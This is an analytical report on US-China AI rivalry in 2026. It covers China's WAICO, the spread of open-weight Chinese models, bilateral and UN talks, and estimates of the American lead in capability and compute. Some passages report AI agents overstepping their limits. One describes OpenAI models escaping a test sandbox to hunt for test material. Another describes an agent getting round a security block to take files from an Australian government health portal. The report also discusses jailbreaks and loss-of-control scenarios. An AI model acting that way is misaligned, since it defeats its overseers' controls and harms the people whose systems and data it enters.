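Just before the Shanghai conference, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) argues that without such models, Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support. Alibaba's Qwen models have nearly a billion downloads. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, Chinese models processed 78% more text than American ones in the last week of June. But OpenRouter's figures leave out companies that buy directly from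 OpenAI or Anthropic, so they probably exaggerate the Chinese share.

This kind of aid is unusually cheap, because the developer has already paid to train the model. China gets goodwill from governments that cannot afford the best American models. Foreign engineers also get used to Chinese tools, which may lead them to use Chinese cloud services and chips later. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China calls it "a once-in-a-generation opportunity to cultivate global dependency on the Chinese stack".

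The recipient also gains a good deal. A health ministry could run such a model on its own servers without paying a licence fee, keep patients' records in the country and adapt the model to a local language. Users who rent access instead still pay far less for the leading Chinese models than for comparable closed American ones, in some cases less than a tenth as much. These price comparisons come from Zhou Li (2026), *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance").

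The risks are harder to estimate. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, warns that wherever people use a Chinese model, it might censor material on topics such as the right to protest. A user with the right skills can retrain an open-weight model, but a small ministry may not know what to look for. Veronika Blablová notes in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that some leading Chinese models are also easier to "jailbreak" (bypass their safeguards with prompts) than comparable Western ones.

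The other worry is dependence. Some Indian start-ups build their first products on American frontier models and then move to Chinese ones to save money. Sameer Patil of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, warns that access to any foreign technology "can be shut down overnight". This risk is greater for a Chinese model rented over the internet than for one the user has downloaded.

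### How Chinese writers read the American controls

The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic on 12 June gave Chinese scholars an example of access to American AI failing. In Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026), published three days later, Yao Xu and Guo Borui analysed the order and Amodei's essay. They read the essay as a commercial and political strategy as much as a plan for governing AI.

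They argue that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and wanted investors to see its safety work as an asset. They share the worry about regulatory capture, and add that compulsory testing would cost Anthropic little because it already does much of it. They think Amodei supported a coalition of democracies and tighter chip controls to try to repair relations with the Trump administration. They point out that he would ban only the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons, which leaves the United States free to use them against foreigners.

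Yao and Guo argue that the strategy then backfired. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company could not easily separate its users by nationality, so it switched off the two models for everyone.

The point about weapons is good, since a coalition that offers outsiders fewer protections will be harder to sell to them. The political explanation is weaker, because Amodei proposed much the same coalition before Trump's re-election and still wants a stricter regulator than the administration does. But even if the analysis is wrong about Amodei's motives, foreign customers can take its warning seriously because they lost access whatever he intended.

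Zhou looks at the government instead and sees Washington abandoning its hands-off approach. Zhou's evidence includes an effort by Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to get leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government would designate. Zhou also contrasts foreign reports that the American military used generative AI to select targets in Iran with the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Zhou thinks this shows a deep contradiction within the US government over who controls AI.

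Chinese writers disagree more about the dangers of the technology itself. Tsinghua CISS, a university research centre in Beijing, argues that American talk of "existential risks" makes Silicon Valley companies look like both the source of the danger and essential partners in controlling it. Yet Qing uses very similar language in *Qiushi*, writing that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, they could develop unintended goals and perhaps even threaten human survival.

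Qing gives no example in that passage, but Zhong Yan had given one in July on *Qiushi*'s website, in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026) ("Who takes the blame if AI gets out of control?"). During a cybersecurity test, OpenAI models broke out of their isolated environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, to look for material about the test. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's drawers. Zhong blames an American approach driven by the market, with little attention to safety, but also thinks the European Union's rules are so strict that they hold back innovation.

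The warning has support from China's top leadership. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in DigiChina that Xi's Shanghai speech contains his first known reference to loss of control specifically over AI, but is unsure whether he means the same danger as Western safety researchers. So far China's rules don't reflect much alarm, since they mainly cover applications and, according to Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, impose only "modest requirements on foundation models".

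### What WAICO can do that the UN cannot

WAICO can start work without waiting for 193 governments to agree. The UN's Global Dialogue has a mandate for only one more session, and its scientific panel declined to recommend policies. Qing complains that talks on a single global technical standard often take years. A smaller organisation with a permanent staff and a rich sponsor could train officials and agree on common technical specifications sooner.

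The organisation could also give its members more weight inside the UN. Basu expects China to use it to build a consensus that members then take to UN negotiations. The 37 signatories make up 19% of the General Assembly and would be a useful bloc if they voted together, though Assembly resolutions are rarely binding. China already chairs a looser group for this purpose with Zambia. That group includes about eighty countries and UN bodies, and it sponsored China's successful 2024 resolution on AI capacity-building.

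None of this gives WAICO power over American companies or a way to settle disputes between the United States and China. WAICO may also worsen a problem Qing describes, in which a growing number of overlapping forums scatter effort. The Chinese reply is that WAICO supports the UN, which China's 2025 action plan calls the "main channel" for governing AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, which lends some support to this reply.

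Sceptics doubt that the organisation will do much. Blablová calls it mostly an "institutionalized container" for projects China already runs with individual countries. Participants in the Brookings discussion saw it as an exercise in optics. They were right that members have made few clear commitments, but wrong that few African countries were involved, since a third of the founders are African. Schaefer adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organisations have not been very successful, though this offer is more attractive than most.

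### Censorship and surveillance

China's record at home matters more to its claim to shape the rules for AI than to the benefits of its cheap models. A clinic in Tanzania can benefit from a Chinese model whatever the police do in Xinjiang. On the rules, Chatham House points out that when Xi says AI must remain under human control, this effectively means control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China.

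Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues in CEIAS that WAICO can have an effect without replacing other institutions. It can train officials, set standards and build networks until Chinese practice looks normal, and members can then promote that practice elsewhere. Caster thinks China's principle of "cyber sovereignty", under which each state governs its own digital space, means deferring to state control of information.

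Qing answers that countries start from different values. In his account, Western governments put the individual first, whereas developing countries see individual and public interests as connected and care more about a fair chance to develop. Xi likewise presents respect for different civilisations as a reason not to impose one model. This argument explains why two governments might disagree about privacy, but it does not help citizens who disagree with their own government. It is also unclear how far Beijing's respect for diversity extends. Taiwan is building a language model with traditional characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities, partly to depend less on Chinese models, and Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting that.

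China's influence here is easy to overstate. Internet shutdowns and content blocking have spread to democracies such as India and Indonesia, which Basu attributes mainly to domestic politics. Pax Silica, the American alternative, doesn't require its members to refrain from AI repression either.

### Whether the models will stay open

China's argument against monopoly would be much weaker if Chinese companies kept their best models to themselves, and there are signs of pressure to do so. Chatham House cites a *Financial Times* report that government agencies have discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' weights. Participants in the Brookings discussion described a shift to "hybrid" openness, in which companies release models in stages.

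Money is one reason for Chinese developers to close their models. Alicia García Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, explains in CEIAS that nobody can charge a lasting premium for a model that anyone can run. Chinese developers are also undercutting one another on price, so they can match frontier models and still make almost no visible profit. Closed products become more tempting as each new model costs more to train.

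Safety is another reason to limit open releases. Qing blames open-source tools for helping criminals mass-produce fake content, and describes flaws in widely used open models that harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026. Anyone who believes frontier models may escape human control has good reason to hesitate before publishing the next one. Arcesati says it isn't clear whether officials are worried about safety or about foreigners acquiring Chinese know-how.

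Chinese officials reply that China remains committed to openness. Xi endorsed open source in Shanghai, and an official quoted in the Shanghai government's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) promised to "provide open-source, high-performance large models to the world". The companies' recent behaviour mostly supports this. According to Zhou, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu all published the full weights of their leading models in 2026. There has been no general retreat from openness, but neither Xi's speech nor WAICO's agreement, as described in published accounts, obliges Chinese companies to release anything.

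## The case for agreement across the divide

The warnings in *Qiushi* about AI escaping human control closely resemble those of American safety researchers, and supporters of a US-China agreement base their case on that overlap. They argue that some dangers of advanced AI threaten every country regardless of which one leads, so rules that exclude a major developer cannot contain them. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that AI "does not stop at borders" (The Statesman, *UN chief Guterres calls for Science-led global AI governance*, 2026).

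An incident in Australia a few months later fits that description. In June a security block stopped an OpenAI agent that was collecting Australian medical data. The agent found a way round the block, entered a government institute's health data portal, took internal files and tried to write to the server, according to CCTV News' *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for US-China AI?"). OpenAI noticed only in August and told the Australian government on 10 September. An Australian rule on how developers train and test their models would have done little to prevent this, since OpenAI builds its agents in the United States.

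The strength of the argument depends on the danger. With cyberattacks and other misuse, every developer that adopts good safeguards removes one source of harm, so a rule that covered only American companies would still be worth having. With loss of control, if a single escaped system could do catastrophic damage, the least careful developer determines the risk for everyone, and a country that slows down alone gives up some of its lead without becoming safe.

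### Through the United Nations

The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, co-chair the 40-member panel. According to UN India, Secretary-General António Guterres wants the panel to replace hype and fear with shared evidence.

The panel warned that AI could do catastrophic damage, on its own or through misuse, according to UNRIC's *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026). It also found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, while reliable ways of controlling agents lag behind. The panel argued that governments need evidence before they regulate, but that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs still declined to recommend policies because they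 thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work.

All 193 UN member states could discuss the findings at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. According to GDN Online, the meeting was never meant to produce a treaty. In the consultations beforehand, governments, unlike most other groups, put capacity-building ahead of safety. A worldwide safety agreement would therefore probably have to offer poorer countries something besides restrictions.

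Guterres made his most specific request on 23 November, at a Special Summit on AI Safety in Barbados. He asked member states to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with credible and independent oversight. They could begin with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses. The next day he told the Security Council that states should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to evaluate and verify their risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

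The Barbados summit also showed what a bargain with poorer countries might include. Participants wanted an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control and proposed regional pools of AI chips to give every country basic computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This resembles the deal behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states gave up weapons and received help with civilian nuclear power. But the summit ended with a call to action, which doesn't oblige anyone to supply the chips or accept the controls.

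The larger obstacle is Washington. The American delegate in Geneva, a White House adviser, talked about adoption and economic growth. Michael Kratsios, who directs White House technology policy, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. A UN framework without American support would omit the country with about three-quarters of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, leaving the gap its supporters are trying to close.

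### Between Washington and Beijing

The second route needs only two governments to agree, though it has not been quick either. In November 2023, the United States and China first agreed to hold official talks on AI, and they met in Geneva the following May. Their presidents affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to resume AI talks.

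By September the US and China had a new reason to talk. CNN reported that month on a near miss from the spring, during the conflict with Iran. According to Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) ("What exactly did the US and China discuss on AI?"), an American military analyst had used a chatbot to process intelligence on a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and it produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft were in the air and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. Huxiu's commentator thinks the near miss pushed the two governments towards a channel for AI incidents, but neither has confirmed a connection.

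Xi's state visit to Washington ended on 25 September with two agreements on AI. One established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and the other was a promise to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments published slightly different versions, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes side by side. The White House called the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name, and wanted the next exchange "by November". Beijing's version had "in November" and kept "AI", although the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the new name.

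| Agreement | What the two governments undertook | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control of decisions to use nuclear weapons | How either side would check |
| Dialogue, September 2026 | To exchange views on AI's risks and benefits | Any limit on development |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | To set up a line for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who answers and what happens next |
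| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in major military operations, by the American account | A published text, and what "involvement" requires |

The dialogue has held at least one session. China's commerce ministry counts a discussion during September's trade talks, before the summit, as the first, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It is less clear whether the November session took place. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' coming meeting in Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue. He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. A week later the talks were still pending, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds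 Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but China's official account of the meeting mentions no separate session.

Accounts of the incident channel also conflict. Kevin Rudd, who heads the Asia Society, told CCTV News that he understood it was already running. Huxiu's commentator, writing in the same period, thought it was only a concept. The United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security, and the commentator worried most that one side might decide alone which incidents qualify.

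On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed in Shenzhen that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he described the agreement as covering "any military decisions", which is far broader. An air-defence system that fires automatically at incoming missiles would violate the broader version but might well comply with the narrower one.

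China's official account doesn't settle which version is right. In Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump"), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times, but the article doesn't mention military decisions. Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

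Human involvement may also be too weak a test. In the case of the Chinese cargo ship, people were involved at every stage. An analyst passed on the chatbot's report, and commanders launched an operation because of it. One person prevented a disaster by doubting the report in time. A useful rule would have to specify how much a commander must check before acting on a machine's advice, and nobody has published such a rule.

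### Proposals to slow down together

None of these agreements commits either country to slow AI development, although some people in the industry want such a commitment. Executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have called for a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to press ahead, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). In a 2026 statement, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support a joint slowdown. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has its own proposal for one, called "Plan A".

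A country that slows down AI development alone may be overtaken. If both slow down, each gets more time to test its models and learn to control them, and neither has to give up its position. The two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers, so an agreement between them would cover most of the frontier even if nobody else signed.

The United States and China would have to agree on what to limit, and the obvious formulas would each put one side at a disadvantage. If both accepted the same ceiling on the size of a training run, the United States would give up much of the benefit of having five times as much compute. If each cut its compute by the same percentage, China would be agreeing to stay in second place. A limit based on what models can do, such as a ban on training systems that improve themselves without human supervision, would avoid this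 problem but would be harder to check.

Trump has shown little interest so far. When he and Xi agreed on the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agreement he had AI executives sign that month relies mainly on self-regulation.

### Verification and bad faith

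An agreement on AI is difficult to verify because much of the important work happens inside computers. A data centre with 100,000 chips is hard to hide from satellites, since at about 1,000 watts per chip it needs at least 100 megawatts. But an outside observer cannot tell whether the chips are training a dangerous new model or answering customers' questions. Sales records would also undercount China's chips if, as Epoch AI estimates, roughly a third of its compute is smuggled. A promise to keep humans in military decisions is harder still to verify, because compliance depends on software and procedures that armed forces keep secret.

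One reply is to start with commitments that need little verification. The United States and the Soviet Union did this after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when slow communication had made a nuclear war more likely. They signed a hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by August. The treaty they concluded that summer to limit nuclear tests left out underground explosions, largely because they couldn't agree on inspections. A channel for reporting AI incidents would be a similar first step, since a government could use it without letting anyone into its data centres. But it wouldn't slow a race, and a government might still hide an embarrassing incident.

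Critics also suspect that China would negotiate in bad faith, either to learn American methods or to slow American companies while Chinese companies carried on. The Trump administration also has serious complaints. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, and in November Bessent said attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models.

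Former American officials reply that Washington needs talks precisely because it doesn't trust Beijing. They argue in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) that safety talks give the United States valuable insight into China's progress and weaknesses. That is reasonable, though Chinese officials would learn about American weaknesses in the same meetings. The two sides would have to share enough about a danger to prevent it without explaining how to exploit it. They could probably do that more easily for a test of whether a model resists shutdown than for a test of how well it breaks into power grids.

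Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, bases his case for agreement on self-interest instead of trust. He told CCTV News that Washington and Moscow could cooperate against nuclear war in the 1950s because neither wanted one, and that no country today wants AI to take over. But everyone could see what a nuclear weapon did, while a government that thinks loss of control of AI is unlikely would see a chance to gain by cheating on an agreement it had signed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a discussion in which participants disagreed about whether Chinese policymakers take catastrophic risks seriously yet.

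### Slow institutions and absent countries

The UN's timetable is slow compared with the technology it is trying to govern. If the length of task that AI agents can handle keeps doubling every four to seven months, it will grow between threefold and eightfold in the year that Guterres has allowed for a framework. His term ends in December 2026, before the second session of the Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027, so a successor will have to finish the work. One speaker in the Brookings discussion thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions instead of building new ones. Participants also doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to an incident with an open-weight model.

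If progress depends on Washington and Beijing, other countries have reason to worry about what the two will decide. Guterres argues that countries exposed to AI should have a voice in decisions about it, according to EconoTimes' *UN chief calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026). The break-in in Australia, in which an American company's agent entered a government system, supports his argument. Canberra would not necessarily have learned of it through a channel between Washington and Beijing. The two powers might also agree on limits that happen to protect their own companies from new competitors.

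Supporters of a bilateral deal can answer that safer frontier AI also helps countries outside the deal, much as fewer nuclear crises helped countries outside arms agreements. This argument is persuasive for loss of control, a danger all countries share. It is less persuasive for the price of access or the handling of other countries' data, where the two powers' interests may differ from everyone else's. Washington and Beijing could also combine the bilateral and UN routes by agreeing on a test or a way of reporting incidents, then opening it to other governments through the UN. Smaller countries would still join after the main decisions had been made, but they would at least receive the warnings.

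### Whether strength helps the talks

Many supporters of a coalition of democracies also want an eventual agreement with China, but they want to gain a larger lead first. Belfield's allied partnership, for example, would share some of its risk assessments with adversaries only in its last phase. Supporters of this approach argue that a government far behind has more to gain from a deal, and that the leading side can offer chips and models in exchange for limits. A long lead would also let the United States pause for a few months without being overtaken.

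Others think this approach harms the talks it is supposed to improve. If the United States spends years denying China chips, Beijing may treat any American safety proposal as another way to keep it behind. The pressure also encourages China to manage without American technology, which reduces what Washington can later offer. Bessent reported few Chinese orders for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip China may buy under licence, while Chinese companies try to build their own supply. He thinks those companies are "probably many years behind". Some participants in the Brookings discussion feared that Pax Silica and WAICO together would harden the world's division into two camps.

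The events of autumn 2026 count against the simple versions of both arguments. China kept talking after the distillation accusations in September, and Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen three days after the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres. So pressure has not stopped China from talking. But the large American advantage in compute has not produced any limits on AI development, and Trump cited the wish to keep that advantage as a reason to avoid limits. An offer of more chips in return for inspections would be a better test of whether strength can secure restraint. The September talks could not test this because the American trade representative had kept chip controls off the agenda.

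## How large the American lead is and whether it can be kept

Plans to use the American lead as a bargaining chip with China or as the core of a coalition assume that the lead is large and will last. In May 2026 Anthropic argued that the right policies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Two months later Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, the new model from China's Moonshot AI, had "vaulted into the top tier". Tests of released models mostly put Chinese developers four to eight months behind in 2026, which supports neither claim very well. The gap in computing power is much wider, and the output of American chip companies is widening it.

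### Turning test scores into months

A gap in months is how old an American model is when a new Chinese model matches it. If a Chinese model comes out in June and performs like an American one from the previous December, the gap is six months. Deciding which American model it matches is hard, because models that do equally well in mathematics may differ greatly in programming.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, uses item response theory, a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI chooses the values of θ and δ that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, giving each subject equal weight.

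CAISI (2026) scored the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on a capability scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would have about a 93% chance of solving a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

The measured size of the American lead depends heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek published, its model was level with American models only two months old. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and included some that developers could not have practised on. DeepSeek's model came within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on three school mathematics contests, which are now too easy to separate the best models. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting programs in another language,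 it scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78%.

CAISI found a smaller gap for the next leading Chinese model, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

| Model and release date | Tester | American model it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, all subjects | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
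| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI, cyberattack skills | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |

Britain's AI Security Institute found a similar result for cyber skills. The institute estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones, down from six to ten months through most of 2025, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026).

Epoch AI combines many tests into its own index. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Dividing a gap in points by the leading models' yearly gain, which Epoch AI estimates at about 14 points since late 2024, also gives a gap in time, but the result can differ. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months and 8 points in the first five months of 2026, while 8 points at 14 a year is nearly seven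 months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier was moving faster than its usual trend.

### Why Kimi K3 looked level

Some of the most quoted figures for the American lead are percentages, which make it look tiny. Stanford University's AI Index put the lead at 2.7% in March 2026 (The Next Web, 2026). That figure compares scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so adding 1,000 points to every score would cut the gap to 1.6% without changing how the models compare. On the standard version of the scale, a 39-point difference means that voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That margin is narrow, but it measures which answers people like and is weak evidence of whether a model can finish a difficult job.

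Bloomberg Intelligence's measure of the AI gap between the US and China fell from 9% in May to 6% in June, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3%. These figures suggest the gap has been closing, but converting them into a lead in months requires knowing how quickly the leading models improve on the same tests.

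Kimi K3 did beat the best American models at building web pages in Arena's tests. On the 35 tests that Moonshot itself published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of the blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

British and American government testers found a much larger gap in hacking ability. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), models tried to exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, against 28.5 for the American leaders. The testers did not give an overall gap in months. By late November the worry was instead that Chinese models might fall behind, by up to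 nine months according to Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026).

Most of these comparisons cover only models that anyone can buy or download. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April, and it scored 57% on the same Chrome test when CAISI ran it, compared with 38% for Anthropic's public model Opus 4.8 and 21% for GLM-5.2. The American lead may therefore be larger than the gap between public models, although Chinese companies could also be holding models back.

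### Counting compute

The size of the compute lead depends on what one counts. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts usually convert chips to "H100-equivalents" by dividing a chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100. This leaves out memory and software. Since Nvidia's software is more mature than Huawei's, the conversion probably overstates how capable Chinese chips are.

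| Measure | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity of data centres, 2026 | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts | about 2 |
| Share of compute in the 500 largest AI supercomputers | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| A leading AI data centre, in H100-equivalents | about 1.1 million | 81,000 | 14 |
| Chips made in 2026 by Nvidia and Huawei, in H100-equivalents | 23 million | 880,000 | 26 |

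The power figures come from *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026), which mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities building by building. China's position looks best on this measure because it has plenty of electricity and the figures don't reflect chip quality. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building power stations could help China catch up. But Huawei's chips do less computation per watt, so China uses up part of its advantage running weaker hardware.

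The UN panel's shares of 75% and 15% probably come from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which collected public information on more than 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. The data are more than a year old. They may also undercount China, since a company with smuggled chips has good reason not to announce them.

Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100-equivalents. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much. Cottier and Bye counted the site's cooling units in satellite images instead of relying on announcements, then estimated how much heat the units could remove and how much power the computers inside could use. They excluded one group of buildings because it had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips, and used Huawei's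 sales to estimate which chips filled the rest. The 90% range for Horinger is 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so Colossus 2 could have anywhere from 8 to 31 times as much computing power.

Comparing one site from each country is not enough to measure the American lead, and a couple of other Chinese data centres may be slightly larger than Horinger. But the size of the largest sites matters because the biggest training runs need many chips in one place or closely linked. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, a rise of about three-quarters. By Epoch AI's count, the capacity of the world's largest site has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, it would more than quadruple over the same period.

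The gap is largest in chip output, where Huawei trails Nvidia in both the number of chips and the performance of each. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million, and each Huawei chip does about a seventh as much work as an Nvidia chip. Nvidia sells to customers around the world, however, so these figures do not show how much computing power each country has installed.

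### Money and users

The United States also has a large lead in money. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, while Alibaba planned $53 billion over three years. Comparing four companies with one exaggerates the gap, but it would still be very large if the comparison included several more Chinese firms of Alibaba's size. Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, had revenue of only $105 million in 2025. Investors valued it at about $65 billion in July 2026, so it can probably raise money faster than it earns it.

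The American lead is weakest in adoption. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American start-ups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the programming tool Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and warned that removing them later would take years.

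The examples show that price can outweigh nationality even in the United States, but they don't show Chinese models' share of the market. Anthropic says that businesses still use Chinese open-weight models less than closed frontier ones. Downloads are a poor measure of use because a company may download a model ten times and never use it, or download it once and serve millions of people with it.

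*Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, a congressional advisory commission on China, argues that permissive licences and low prices encourage wide use of Chinese models, which helps their developers improve them faster. It warns that American companies could keep a narrow lead in capability but lose the world's users and the power to set technical standards. A six-month lead is worth less commercially if most customers are happy with last year's performance.

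### Anthropic's 12 to 24 months

Anthropic's range is a forecast for 2028 that depends on new policy. The US government would have to stop smuggling and distillation, close off foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking tools. Anthropic supports the forecast with estimates of chip supply.

In one analysis, Huawei makes 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Epoch AI's separate model is consistent with the 2026 figure, with 6% as the upper extreme. The drop to 2% assumes that Nvidia's next chips arrive on time and that Huawei cannot get much more high-bandwidth memory. The memory assumption looks fairly safe. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028 if it relied only on Chinese-made memory, and that even smuggling in ten times China's own supply in 2028 would raise it only to about 11%.

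Anthropic also cites an estimate that the United States will have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington strengthens its restrictions. The current ratio is closer to five, based on the UN panel's figures.

A rough calculation converts these ratios into months of delay. The compute used to train notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year since 2010, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If compute alone determined capability, a country with an eleventh as much would reach each level of capability 20 months later (log 11 / log 4.1 = 1.7 years). A country with a fifth as much would be 14 months behind. This assumes that both countries put the same share of their chips into their largest training runs.

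Anthropic's range is therefore about what one would expect if only chips mattered. But Chinese models are four to eight months behind, not 14, so their developers seem to be making up six to ten months by other means. To get a lead of 12 months or more, the United States would have to block most of those means as well as keep its advantage in chips. That seems possible but unlikely, given how many of them there are.

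### How the lead shrinks

**Legal chip sales** are the factor Washington controls most directly. In December 2025, Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the revenue. The next month, the Commerce Department stopped presuming it would refuse export applications and began judging them case by case. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Because an H200 is about as fast as an H100 at arithmetic, those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's output for the year. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s so far.

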